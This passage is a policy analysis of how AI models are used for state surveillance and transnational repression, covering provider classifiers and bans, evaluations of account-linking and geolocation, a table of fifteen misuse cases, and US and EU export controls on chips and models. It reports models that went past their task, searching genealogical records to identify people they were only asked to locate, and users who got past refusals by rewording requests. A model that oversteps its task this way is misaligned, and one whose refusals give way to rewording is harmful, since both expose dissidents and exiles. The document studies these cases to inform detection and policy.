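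Anthropic recently introduced classifiers for high-yield explosives and weapons development, but it is unclear whether it has an equivalent for surveillance. The introduction to Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) mentions new classifiers against misuse for surveillance and weapons, but the conclusion describes only weapons classifiers. In the surveillance cases, Anthropic says it improved its ability to detect the methods it had observed and is tracking some of the users' "digital signatures". This should help it catch an office that returns with the same templates, but may help less with one it has never encountered.

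A classifier built to detect state surveillance would mostly flag other users, because few accounts belong to security offices. A state that searches its population for dissidents has the same problem. Suppose a provider has ten million accounts, 100 of them belong to security offices, and the classifier judges 99 per cent of accounts correctly. It would flag 99 of the offices and about 100,000 other users. Many of those users might be journalists, aid workers or human rights researchers, who also follow protests and look up dissidents. A provider that banned every flagged account would cut off some of the people its rules protect, so it needs investigators to decide which flags are correct.

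### Finding people from fragments

Anthropic also tested how well models perform some of the tasks such a classifier would have to catch. It compared four of its own models with two Chinese open-weight models, Kimi K3 and GLM 5.2.

One test used invented social media content about protest movements in Mexico City and Kolkata. In 200 tasks, the models had to work out which accounts on WhatsApp, Telegram, Instagram and Facebook belonged to the same person, and sort people into categories such as targets, close associates and bystanders. Anthropic scored both parts with F1, the measure Britain used to test Consult. Its Mythos Preview model scored highest on both. Kimi K3 was about as good as the leading models at linking accounts in the easy and medium tasks, but fell behind when the material was noisier and the invented people were more careful.

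The median task contained about 37,000 words, which would take a person roughly two and a half hours to read. Mythos Preview produced its full assessment of a task that long in about 11 minutes. A model wrote the posts, and Anthropic acknowledges that they were repetitive and unnatural, so the scores are more useful for comparing models than for predicting how well a model would do against a real movement.

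Two other tests used real data. In the first, the models had to say where each of 6,000 Flickr photographs was taken, without search tools or hidden location data. In the second, they used a search tool and one week of each person's tweets to estimate where 1,697 people in a 2010 dataset lived.

| Model | Photos: median error | Photos: placed within 1 km | Tweets: median error |
|---|---|---|---|
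| Mythos Preview | 37 km | 23.7% | 20.1 km |
| Mythos 5 | 47 km | 23.1% | 20.9 km |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% | 21.7 km |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% | 31.3 km |
| Kimi K3 | 385 km | 16.7% | 26.4 km |

In an earlier study, the best players of GeoGuessr, a game in which people guess where street images were taken, had a median error of 151 km. The comparison is rough because the players saw different pictures and could look around the scene.

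In the tweet test, a guess that is 20 km off usually identifies the right metropolitan area but not the house. At least one of the six models reliably placed 135 of the people, or 8 per cent, within a kilometre of home. Of these, 95 had mentioned a place such as a dormitory, venue or street. Another 17 had left only clues such as slang, transit lines and local television, and Anthropic thinks the models located the other 23 mostly by lucky guesses. A human analyst would also notice a street name, but would not have time to read everyone's posts.

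The tweets had been public for years, so Anthropic checked whether the models had memorized the answers. When given only the dataset's pseudonyms for 185 people, no model did better than always guessing New York City. Anthropic also blocked searches that quoted a tweet at length, so an unrestricted user might get smaller errors. The models regularly tried to identify people even though their task was only to locate them. In one case, both Mythos models searched genealogical records for a surname from a post about somebody's late grandmother, but their guesses were still about 90 km from the person's home.

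These abilities matter most for exiles. A state can often use its own phone and identity registers to match a citizen's account to a home address, but it has no such registers for people in Vancouver or Istanbul. The tests don't measure how often a model would agree to do this for a security office.

### Investigators, bans and tips

Human investigators have the most complete view because they can compare conversations from different weeks, connect accounts that share infrastructure, and look up the institutions that users mention. But Anthropic acknowledges that it can no longer see an influence operation directly once the material leaves its service, and it then depends on public posts and outside researchers.

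Outside tips led the provider to the Central African and Kenyan operations, but it found the Malaysian platform and the Iranian propaganda offices itself. It does not say how it first noticed any of the surveillance cases, so readers cannot tell whether classifiers, chance or tips exposed most of them.

The provider closes the accounts when investigators are confident enough. In its chapter on weapons, Anthropic defines "disrupted" as having banned every account it could link to the user, so the user may still have others. When it published its report, Anthropic was still mapping the wider networks behind the Chinese "stability maintenance" accounts and the Chinese opinion-monitoring contractor, and it expected the Bangladeshi operator to try to open new accounts.

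Providers can also warn each other. Anthropic shares identifiers such as web domains and the names of fake accounts with other companies, and sometimes with the authorities. That can expose a user who switches to another assistant but keeps the same habits or infrastructure. But Malaysia's communications regulator was still waiting for a reply from Anthropic in November.

### What happened in fifteen cases

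The table compares the outcomes that OpenAI and Anthropic have published. "None reported" means only that the provider mentions no refusal.

| Case | Did the model refuse? | How far had the work gone? | Did it outlast the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese protest monitor (ChatGPT) | None reported | Code in development, sales pitch written | Unknown; code used Llama |
| Social media "probe" and Uyghur travel warnings (ChatGPT) | None reported | Proposals | Unknown |
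| Police official's "cyber special operations" (ChatGPT) | Refused to plan one campaign, later edited a report on it | Large operation under way | Unknown; operation did not depend on ChatGPT |
| "Key persons" tracking system (ChatGPT) | Gave general advice but no collection method | Outline | Unknown |
| Three "stability maintenance" accounts (Claude) | Refused once, then complied | Daily reports, working database link | Unknown |
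| Opinion-monitoring contractor (Claude) | None reported | Daily briefings | Unknown |
| Religious-affairs office (Claude) | None reported | Thousands of investigations a month | Unknown |
| Recruitment of informants on Uyghurs in Syria (Claude) | Refused several requests | Conversations with possible informants | Unknown |
| Iranian units behind Arman (Claude) | Refused open profiling, built many tools | Tools in use | Unknown; tools do not need Claude |
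| Mali's Lakana 360 (Claude) | None reported | Platform built | Yes |
| S2T's Gulf platform (Claude) | None reported | Pilot | Unknown |
| Iranian propaganda offices (Claude) | None reported | Posts on Iranian channels | Unknown |
| Radio station in Bangui (Claude) | Refused to name people as militants | Daily broadcasts | Unknown; station dates from 2017 |
| Malaysian election platform (Claude) | Refused some requests, then accepted milder wording | Fake accounts and news site online | Unknown |
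| Kenyan tweets (Claude) | None reported | Posts published | Unknown |

In seven of the fifteen cases, the model refused at least part of what the user wanted, but the user still got other help in all seven. Only Mali's platform is known to have kept running after a ban. The outcome of a ban is usually unknown because the provider loses its best source of information when it closes the account.

Citizen Lab's researchers credit Anthropic with repeatedly stopping operations before large-scale deployment, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), anoni.net's summary of their commentary. The S2T pilot fits that description, but most of the other Claude users in the table had already made the work part of a daily routine, delivered a finished tool or published their material.

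Timing mattered less in the case of the Chinese police official, because ChatGPT played such a small part in the operation. The Online Citizen's *OpenAI reveals Chinese influence operation targeting dissidents through ChatGPT data* (2026) reports that Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's principal investigator, described the effort as industrialised. The official used ChatGPT to polish progress reports, so closing that account could hardly stop the hundreds of operators involved.

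### Why these cases give no detection rate

Nobody can calculate what share of the operations on its service a provider detects, because nobody knows how many it missed. The number it found is not public either, because both companies publish only selected cases. Operations are also difficult to count. For example, Anthropic treats 16 accounts in two Iranian units as one case, and one Bangladeshi operator's 29 accounts as another.

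Outside researchers could roughly estimate a provider's detection rate by finding operations independently and checking how many the provider had already found. If they discovered 20 operations that used Claude, and Anthropic had already found five of them by itself, Anthropic's detection rate would be about a quarter, as long as those 20 were no easier or harder to find than the rest. This method could work for propaganda, which has to appear in public, but it would work badly for surveillance, because a file on a dissident may never leave the office that ordered it. A provider could instead have testers run mock surveillance operations and count how many its investigators noticed.

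### Warning targets and keeping evidence

In the commentary *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, which the legal and policy journal Just Security published on 12 October 2026, Pundyk and colleagues call on AI companies to do more about transnational repression. They want providers to treat it as its own category, separate from domestic surveillance and influence operations, and to report on it in a standard form. They base these proposals on United Nations principles under which companies should address human rights harms they are involved in.

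Pundyk and colleagues also want providers to warn the people at risk. Google and Apple already notify their own users about state-backed attacks, but a Tibetan monk whom an official looks up on Claude may never have had an account. They therefore suggest notifying whole communities, in languages and formats their members can understand.

Individual warnings would be more useful, but they raise a privacy problem. To reach the monk, Anthropic would have to identify him and find his contact details, perhaps from the file the official had compiled. A community notice avoids this but may be too vague to act on. In earlier interviews by the same researchers, people who had faced digital threats described fear and isolation, and some had withdrawn from activism. A warning that unnamed Uyghurs in Turkey are under surveillance could have the same effects.

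A warning can also lead people to accuse the wrong person. Anthropic is unsure, for example, who was behind the recruitment effort in Syria. If it told Uyghurs there that somebody was recruiting informants, they might suspect a neighbour who had ignored the recruiters' messages or never received one. A provider can reduce this danger by describing how the recruiters approach people, leaving out names, and saying how sure it is.

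To improve detection, the researchers suggest looking for social media monitoring combined with locating people, profiling their vulnerabilities and inferring their politics, instead of looking for obvious words about repression. The Syrian case had all four activities. The user gave Claude messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups, looked for Uyghur businesses, and picked out people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. A classifier for this combination would produce fewer false alarms than one that flagged every search for a dissident. It could still flag a group that investigates threats against exiles, and it would probably have missed the code for Mali's platform.

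Pundyk and colleagues' last proposal is that providers keep detailed records of each incident, including evidence of who was responsible. According to *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應*, the Chinese version of the summary, victims have already brought civil cases and prosecutors have opened criminal investigations in cases where digital repression led to physical harm. A provider that deletes a banned user's conversations might destroy the only proof that an official had asked for the route of a march. But the same records contain dossiers on the victims, which hackers could steal or a government could demand. They acknowledge that what a company should keep depends on local law and remains in dispute. Keeping the records under strict access controls for a fixed period would reduce the risk, though a lawsuit may begin years after the surveillance, when the records may be gone.

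The summary's writers found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI by 8 November.

### What a ban costs the user

Providers can't take any of these steps once a user has moved to a model that runs on the user's own machines. Anthropic's Jacob Klein told Sabin that some users had done so, but neither he nor Anthropic's report gives the number who moved or how long it took them.

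The delay probably depends on what Claude was doing. Much of the desk work is easy to transfer. The Chinese contractor's operating manual and the state security bureau's instructions are text, so staff could give them to another model with few changes. The replacement need not be much worse. In the tweet test, Kimi K3 was slightly more accurate than Sonnet 5 and slightly less accurate than Opus 5, and the surveillance users had relied on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

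Losing access to the best model may hurt programmers more than other users. Anthropic's evaluation also had models write software to steer a simulated drone into a parked, brightly coloured vehicle. Opus 5's code hit the vehicle in 80 per cent of launches, compared with 15 per cent for Kimi K3 and 5 per cent for Sonnet 5. Drone guidance is very different from a telephone database, but the gap suggests that losing the best coding model could slow down someone like the Malian consultant considerably more than it would someone who summarises news.

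Some users already have a replacement when a provider bans them. A Chinese military researcher in Anthropic's report ran a self-hosted model alongside Claude, and the police official's colleagues had reportedly tried DeepSeek and Qwen. Others would have to find a suitable model, get machines powerful enough to run it or pay a company to host it, and then reconnect their databases. That could take a well-staffed bureau a few days and a small office much longer.

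A provider could leave an account open for a while to learn more about it, since a banned user may move somewhere the provider cannot watch. But the provider's model would meanwhile keep producing files on people who might be arrested. A few days of extra evidence might help the provider identify linked accounts or warn the targets. Months of observation are much harder to justify, especially when the user is building software that will keep working after the account closes.

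## Export controls on chips, models and surveillance tools

A government office that switches to a downloaded model after a ban still needs chips to run it, and American companies design most of the best ones. Governments can restrict the supply of these chips through export controls, which are laws that require a licence to send certain goods, software or technology to certain countries or users. The rules on chips are the most detailed, but they do little to stop an office from sorting citizens' posts, because this takes very few chips.

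| Target | Main rules | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | US licences for advanced AI chips | In force, and newly extended to rented chips |
| Models | US control on some closed models | Withdrawn without ever being enforced |
| Buyers | US Entity List | In force |
| Purpose | US crime-control rules, EU rules on cyber-surveillance | In force, mainly for specialised equipment |

### Chip sales to China, from the H20 to the H200

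The United States first restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and administers these rules, revised the limits a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made a weaker chip called the H20 to stay within them. The Trump administration halted H20 sales too in April 2025, then allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*).

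In January 2025, days before President Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have created a worldwide licensing system that treated countries differently according to how much the US trusted them. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS did not formally withdraw it until November 2026.

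An older rule still requires sellers to get a licence to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters or a parent company in an arms-embargoed country. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau* (2026) explains that the rule applies wherever those companies operate outside the United States. More than 20 countries are under embargo, including China, Iran and Sudan, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026).

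BIS relaxed its policy for China itself in January 2026, moving applications to export Nvidia's H200 and comparable chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review (Federal Register, 2026). The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000. TPP is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works with. The H200's TPP is about 15,800.

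To qualify, a seller has to certify that American customers will not face shortages and that it will ship at most half as many of the chips to China and Macau as to American customers. An American laboratory has to test the chips, and the buyer has to keep out unauthorised remote users. These conditions protect American supply and guard against military use and diversion, but none directly concerns censorship or the surveillance of a buyer's own users.

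By 11 May 2026 BIS had approved 879,868 of these chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million that Nvidia and its competitor AMD had applied to sell, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Tencent and Baidu sell the censorship software that Ryan and colleagues described. These companies do much besides censorship, and there is no evidence that they wanted the chips for it, but the licensing policy did not rule out that use.

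After the US approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026)). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people who said Kessler had been pressing staff to approve the sales faster. In November, Nvidia reported that it had sold $2.4 billion of the chips to China and had stopped shipping them (AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)). At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the same week that the "proper chip restrictions are in place", so the licensing policy remains open even though shipments have stopped.

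### Twenty-three chips for 100 million posts

Suppose a Chinese office wants to sort 100 million posts a day by subject and political sensitivity. Each post, with the instructions, takes up 500 tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads. The office uses a model with 8 billion parameters, the size of the Llama model in the "Peer Review" protest monitor. A model performs about two operations per parameter for each token, so the day's work is:

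2 × (8 × 10⁹) × 500 × 10⁸ = 8 × 10²⁰ operations

An H200 can perform nearly 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If it sustains 4 × 10¹⁴, then in the 86,400 seconds of a day it does:

(4 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations

Dividing the first figure by the second gives about 23 chips. Three standard servers with eight chips each would be enough.

This estimate is low in some ways. People post more in the evening than at dawn, so an office that wanted immediate results would need spare capacity. Models also write more slowly than they read, because they produce answers one token at a time, so asking for a paragraph of reasons would take much more computing time than asking for a label. Small models are also poor at some of the work. In the test by Wang and colleagues, several models in the 8-billion-parameter class could not identify Uyghur. Switching to DeepSeek's V3 models, which use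 about 37 billion parameters for each token, would raise the number to about 107 chips. Even if all these complications together multiplied the original figure by ten, the office would need only 230 chips.

Few offices would read that much. GoLaxy's weekly report on Taiwan covered about 90,000 items a day. On the same assumptions, one chip could sort a day's items in half an hour. The Chinese contractor that gave Claude about 30 articles a day could have done that work on a good desktop computer.

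### Training and video need far more

Training a model takes much more computing power than running one. Meta used about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train the largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024. The office's 23 chips would need about 130 years to do the same training, and finishing in 90 days would take roughly 12,000 chips. The leading models of 2026 probably took at least ten times as much computing. Chip controls can therefore make it much harder for a Chinese company to develop a leading model, but the office can run a good published model on three servers.

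Video is more demanding than text as well. Suppose a city has 100,000 cameras, and a model of the same size examines one picture per second from each, at 250 tokens a picture:

100,000 × 250 × 2 × (8 × 10⁹) = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

That requires 1,000 chips. Covering 100 million cameras this way would take a million chips, more than BIS had approved for all Chinese companies by May. At that scale, a chip shortage would limit what a state could do.

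A city could reduce its requirement from 1,000 chips to ten by sending only one picture in a hundred to the language model. Much smaller programs, some of which run inside the camera, can match faces and read number plates, and the city could use them to choose which pictures to send. The controls would mainly affect a state that wanted a written description of everything its cameras recorded.

### Why advanced chips may still matter

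Authoritarian states depend on the advanced chips used to train their models. Their offices need only a few chips because companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have already used thousands for training. If those companies had fewer chips, their next models might be worse at recognising satire or reading Tibetan. Monitoring would continue but improve more slowly.

Chinese companies behave as if they need American chips. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled chips and chips rented abroad probably provide almost half of China's computing power for AI. If that is right, better enforcement could greatly affect the Chinese companies that train models.

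*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. At 1.5 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be 750,000 to a million chips. Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China's recorded server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's recorded server exports to China. China records where a server was made, while Taiwan records where it was sent, so a Taiwanese server that travels through Malaysia appears only in China's figures.

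The mismatch proves that servers take indirect routes, but not that anyone smuggled them, since the same customs category includes ordinary servers that China may buy freely. The prices are more suspicious, because servers that reached China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary machines. Nanos and colleagues sell data on the chip industry, and their total relies partly on private sources, so outsiders can't check all of it. But few people still deny that smuggling happens. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive has conceded this after years of denying it.

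Even very strict enforcement might not keep servers from the monitoring office. Three would cost about $1.2 million at those prices. Customs officers would have to stop nearly every smuggled server to keep three away from a determined security service. The service could also take servers from a Chinese company that had bought them legally.

The office could also use Chinese chips. Huawei's Ascend 910C has a peak speed of about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. If less mature software limited it to a quarter of that speed, the office would need about 46 chips. Kessler estimated in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. That many would be enough for more than 4,000 offices of this size, though it was a severe shortage for companies training models. Huawei also has difficulty expanding production because it depends on foreign high-speed memory, which the United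 States has also restricted. China Mobile's Tibet branch was already planning to run its Tibetan model on Huawei chips in 2025.

Chip controls probably affect the quality of China's future models more than its police's ability to use present ones. That is roughly what the Bureau of Industry and Security wants from them. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies the newest controls with dangers such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and "weaponized disinformation", but does not mention surveillance of a government's own citizens among its examples.

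### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally get around the limits by renting computing power. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that selling computing power over a network was not an export, because the chips stayed where they were (*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). According to Grunewald, the Singapore-based company Megaspeed bought at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia servers to rent to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. American investigators also suspect Megaspeed of smuggling chips into China. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Singapore has investigated whether the company made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere.

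The new BIS rule took effect on 19 November. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre now needs a licence if they know the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country. The rule also requires licences for chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because traders there might pass the chips on to others, not because of how those governments treat their citizens.

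"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Even for chips at the upper limit of the January policy, that allows:

12,000,000 ÷ 21,000 ≈ 571 chips

The 23 chips come to less than 483,000 TPP, or about 4 per cent of the threshold. A data centre could rent out 571 such chips to Chinese companies without crossing it, enough to do the monitoring office's work about 25 times over, or read 2.5 billion posts a day. BIS did not set the threshold with reading posts in mind. It does add up the capacity of data centres that work together as one system, so a company can't avoid the rule simply by dividing a large training project among connected buildings.

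Data centres that already rent out more than this have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, the programs that choose which products or posts to show people. BIS reasons that they do not pose the same threat to national security. But a platform can use a recommender to censor citizens without deleting anything, by ranking complaints about an official so low that hardly anyone sees them.

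There are still other ways to rent chips. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The House of Representatives has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access more generally, and senators have proposed tracking chips after sale. Tracking might reveal a shipment of thousands of chips to the wrong country, but it would be less useful against three servers inside an approved data centre that belonged to a company with police customers.

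### Controls on models and the copying of answers

The AI Diffusion Rule also contained the only American export control aimed directly at AI models. It would have required a licence to export a model's weights, the parameters needed to run it. The control covered only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. BIS withdrew it with the rest of the rule.

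Keeping the control would not have affected the cases in China, Iran or Mali, because the people who used Claude sent requests to Anthropic's service and never had the model's weights. BIS has long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server is not an export if they can't download it and receive no controlled code or technology. Anthropic's own country block is therefore the main, though incomplete, barrier to using Claude in China.

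The control exempted open-weight models. American export rules generally do not apply to software that its developer has published for anyone to download, so an Iranian security unit can download a Llama model without a licence. Congress could change that for future models, but doing so would considerably harm researchers and small companies. It would also do little to limit domestic monitoring in China, because DeepSeek and Alibaba publish their own models and nobody can recall the copies that already exist.

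A company can also obtain some of a closed model's abilities without its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and trains a weaker model to produce similar answers. Developers often distill their own models, but in February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the developer of Kimi) and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

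Anthropic said that in some requests DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to politically sensitive questions, including ones about dissidents and party leaders, probably to teach its own models to avoid those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used an American model to help build censorship into its own.

Anthropic is making these allegations about its competitors and also campaigns for stricter chip controls, so it has two reasons to emphasise the problem. However, it holds the account records, which nobody else can see. If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion, only about a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained its V3 model. A good answer from Claude is far more useful for training than an average web page of the same length, so copying can improve a model considerably, but it can't replace the original training, which needs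 the chips.

Export law is a poor tool against distillation because the text crosses the border a few paragraphs at a time, and most of it is harmless. The model's provider has a better chance of detecting distillation, by looking for thousands of accounts sending similar questions.

### Naming particular buyers

Suppliers need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send American goods, software or technology to anyone on its Entity List, and BIS usually refuses. In October 2019 BIS added 28 Chinese organisations to the list for their part in the repression of Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies in the region and eight were companies, including the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the facial-recognition developers SenseTime and Megvii, and iFlyTek.

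BIS listed the Israeli spyware company NSO Group in 2021. In 2022 it listed Tiandy, a Chinese camera company that it linked to Xinjiang and Iran's Revolutionary Guard. In January 2025 it added Zhipu, the developer of the GLM models, for helping to modernise China's military.

A listing has an advantage over the chip rules because it is based on what the buyer does. A listed Xinjiang police bureau can't lawfully receive even a fairly ordinary American server without a licence. Being listed also damages a company's reputation and discourages banks and investors from dealing with it.

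But the listed companies have kept developing AI. Five years after iFlyTek's listing, Chinese courts were using its Spark model. The company has also trained its models on Huawei chips. Zhipu has continued to publish open-weight models, including the GLM-5 that CEIAS tested in 2026. The listing may have slowed both companies, but nobody can observe what they would have built with unrestricted supplies.

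A list of names is also easy to evade, since a listed company can buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS began automatically restricting companies at least half owned by listed firms. It suspended this "Affiliates Rule" from 10 November 2025 through 9 November 2026 as part of a trade deal with China, according to Husch Blackwell's *BIS Suspends “Affiliates Rule” for One Year Following U.S. Agreement with China* (2025). Even with the rule in force, U.S. officials would struggle to keep track of the many local vendors of opinion monitoring, such as a small company that a hospital hires to follow complaints.

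### Equipment made for surveillance

Some controls depend on what a product is for. American crime-control rules require a licence to export police equipment, such as fingerprint and voice-print identification systems, to most countries outside a group of close allies. Officials consider whether the buyer is likely to use the equipment to violate human rights, and since 2020 they have applied the same test to most other licence applications. In 2024 BIS proposed extending the rules to facial-recognition systems designed for mass surveillance, but the Biden administration left office without completing the change.

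The European Union's Regulation 2021/821 requires licences for listed products such as equipment that intercepts mobile phone traffic. National authorities can also require a licence for an unlisted cyber-surveillance product if the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious violations of human rights. This allows them to control new products that have not yet been added to the list. An exporter who becomes aware that a product is intended for such a use must tell the authorities.

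The clause covers only products "specially designed to enable the covert surveillance of natural persons". S2T's platform, with its political profiles and invented personas, might well qualify if a European company exported it. A general-purpose assistant would not, because its developer designed it for many uses. The word "covert" also makes it unclear whether the clause covers visible systems, such as cameras in a public square.

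Mali's Lakana 360, which uses voice recognition and intercepted calls, would have been an obvious candidate for both sets of rules if a foreign company had sold it as a finished product. But a consultant, probably a local one, wrote it with Claude, so there was no shipment for customs to inspect. The United States also controls software for secretly intercepting communications, but it is unclear how those rules apply when an American company's model writes such code piece by piece for a customer abroad. Even if they require a licence, the company would have to recognise what it was exporting, which Anthropic has already had difficulty doing.

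### What China sells abroad

American and European controls have least effect on equipment that China makes and sells itself. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), by Beraja and colleagues, counted 201 international facial recognition deals with Chinese sellers and 128 with American ones, all from before the present generation of language models.

Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy this technology from China. They did not show the same preference for American AI or for other advanced Chinese technologies, so a general tendency of poorer or less democratic countries to buy Chinese goods does not fully explain the pattern. Like Chinese local governments before them, they were especially likely to buy in years of domestic unrest.

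The timing suggests that governments wanted the technology for control, but it does not prove that the purchases made them more repressive. A government frightened by protests may buy cameras and arrest opponents in the same year, but it might have made the arrests without the cameras. Counting deals also gives a small pilot the same weight as a system for an entire capital. The American total shows that Chinese companies are far from the only suppliers.

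The United States can restrict some of these exports when they contain American technology. In May 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips without authorisation could violate its rules even outside the United States, because Huawei had probably used American technology to make them. The warning may deter an international bank more than an interior ministry that already buys its cameras from China.

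Language models make exports of surveillance tools harder to count and even harder to stop. A ministry that wanted facial recognition had to sign a contract and install cameras, but it can monitor social media posts with a downloaded copy of Qwen and a few servers.
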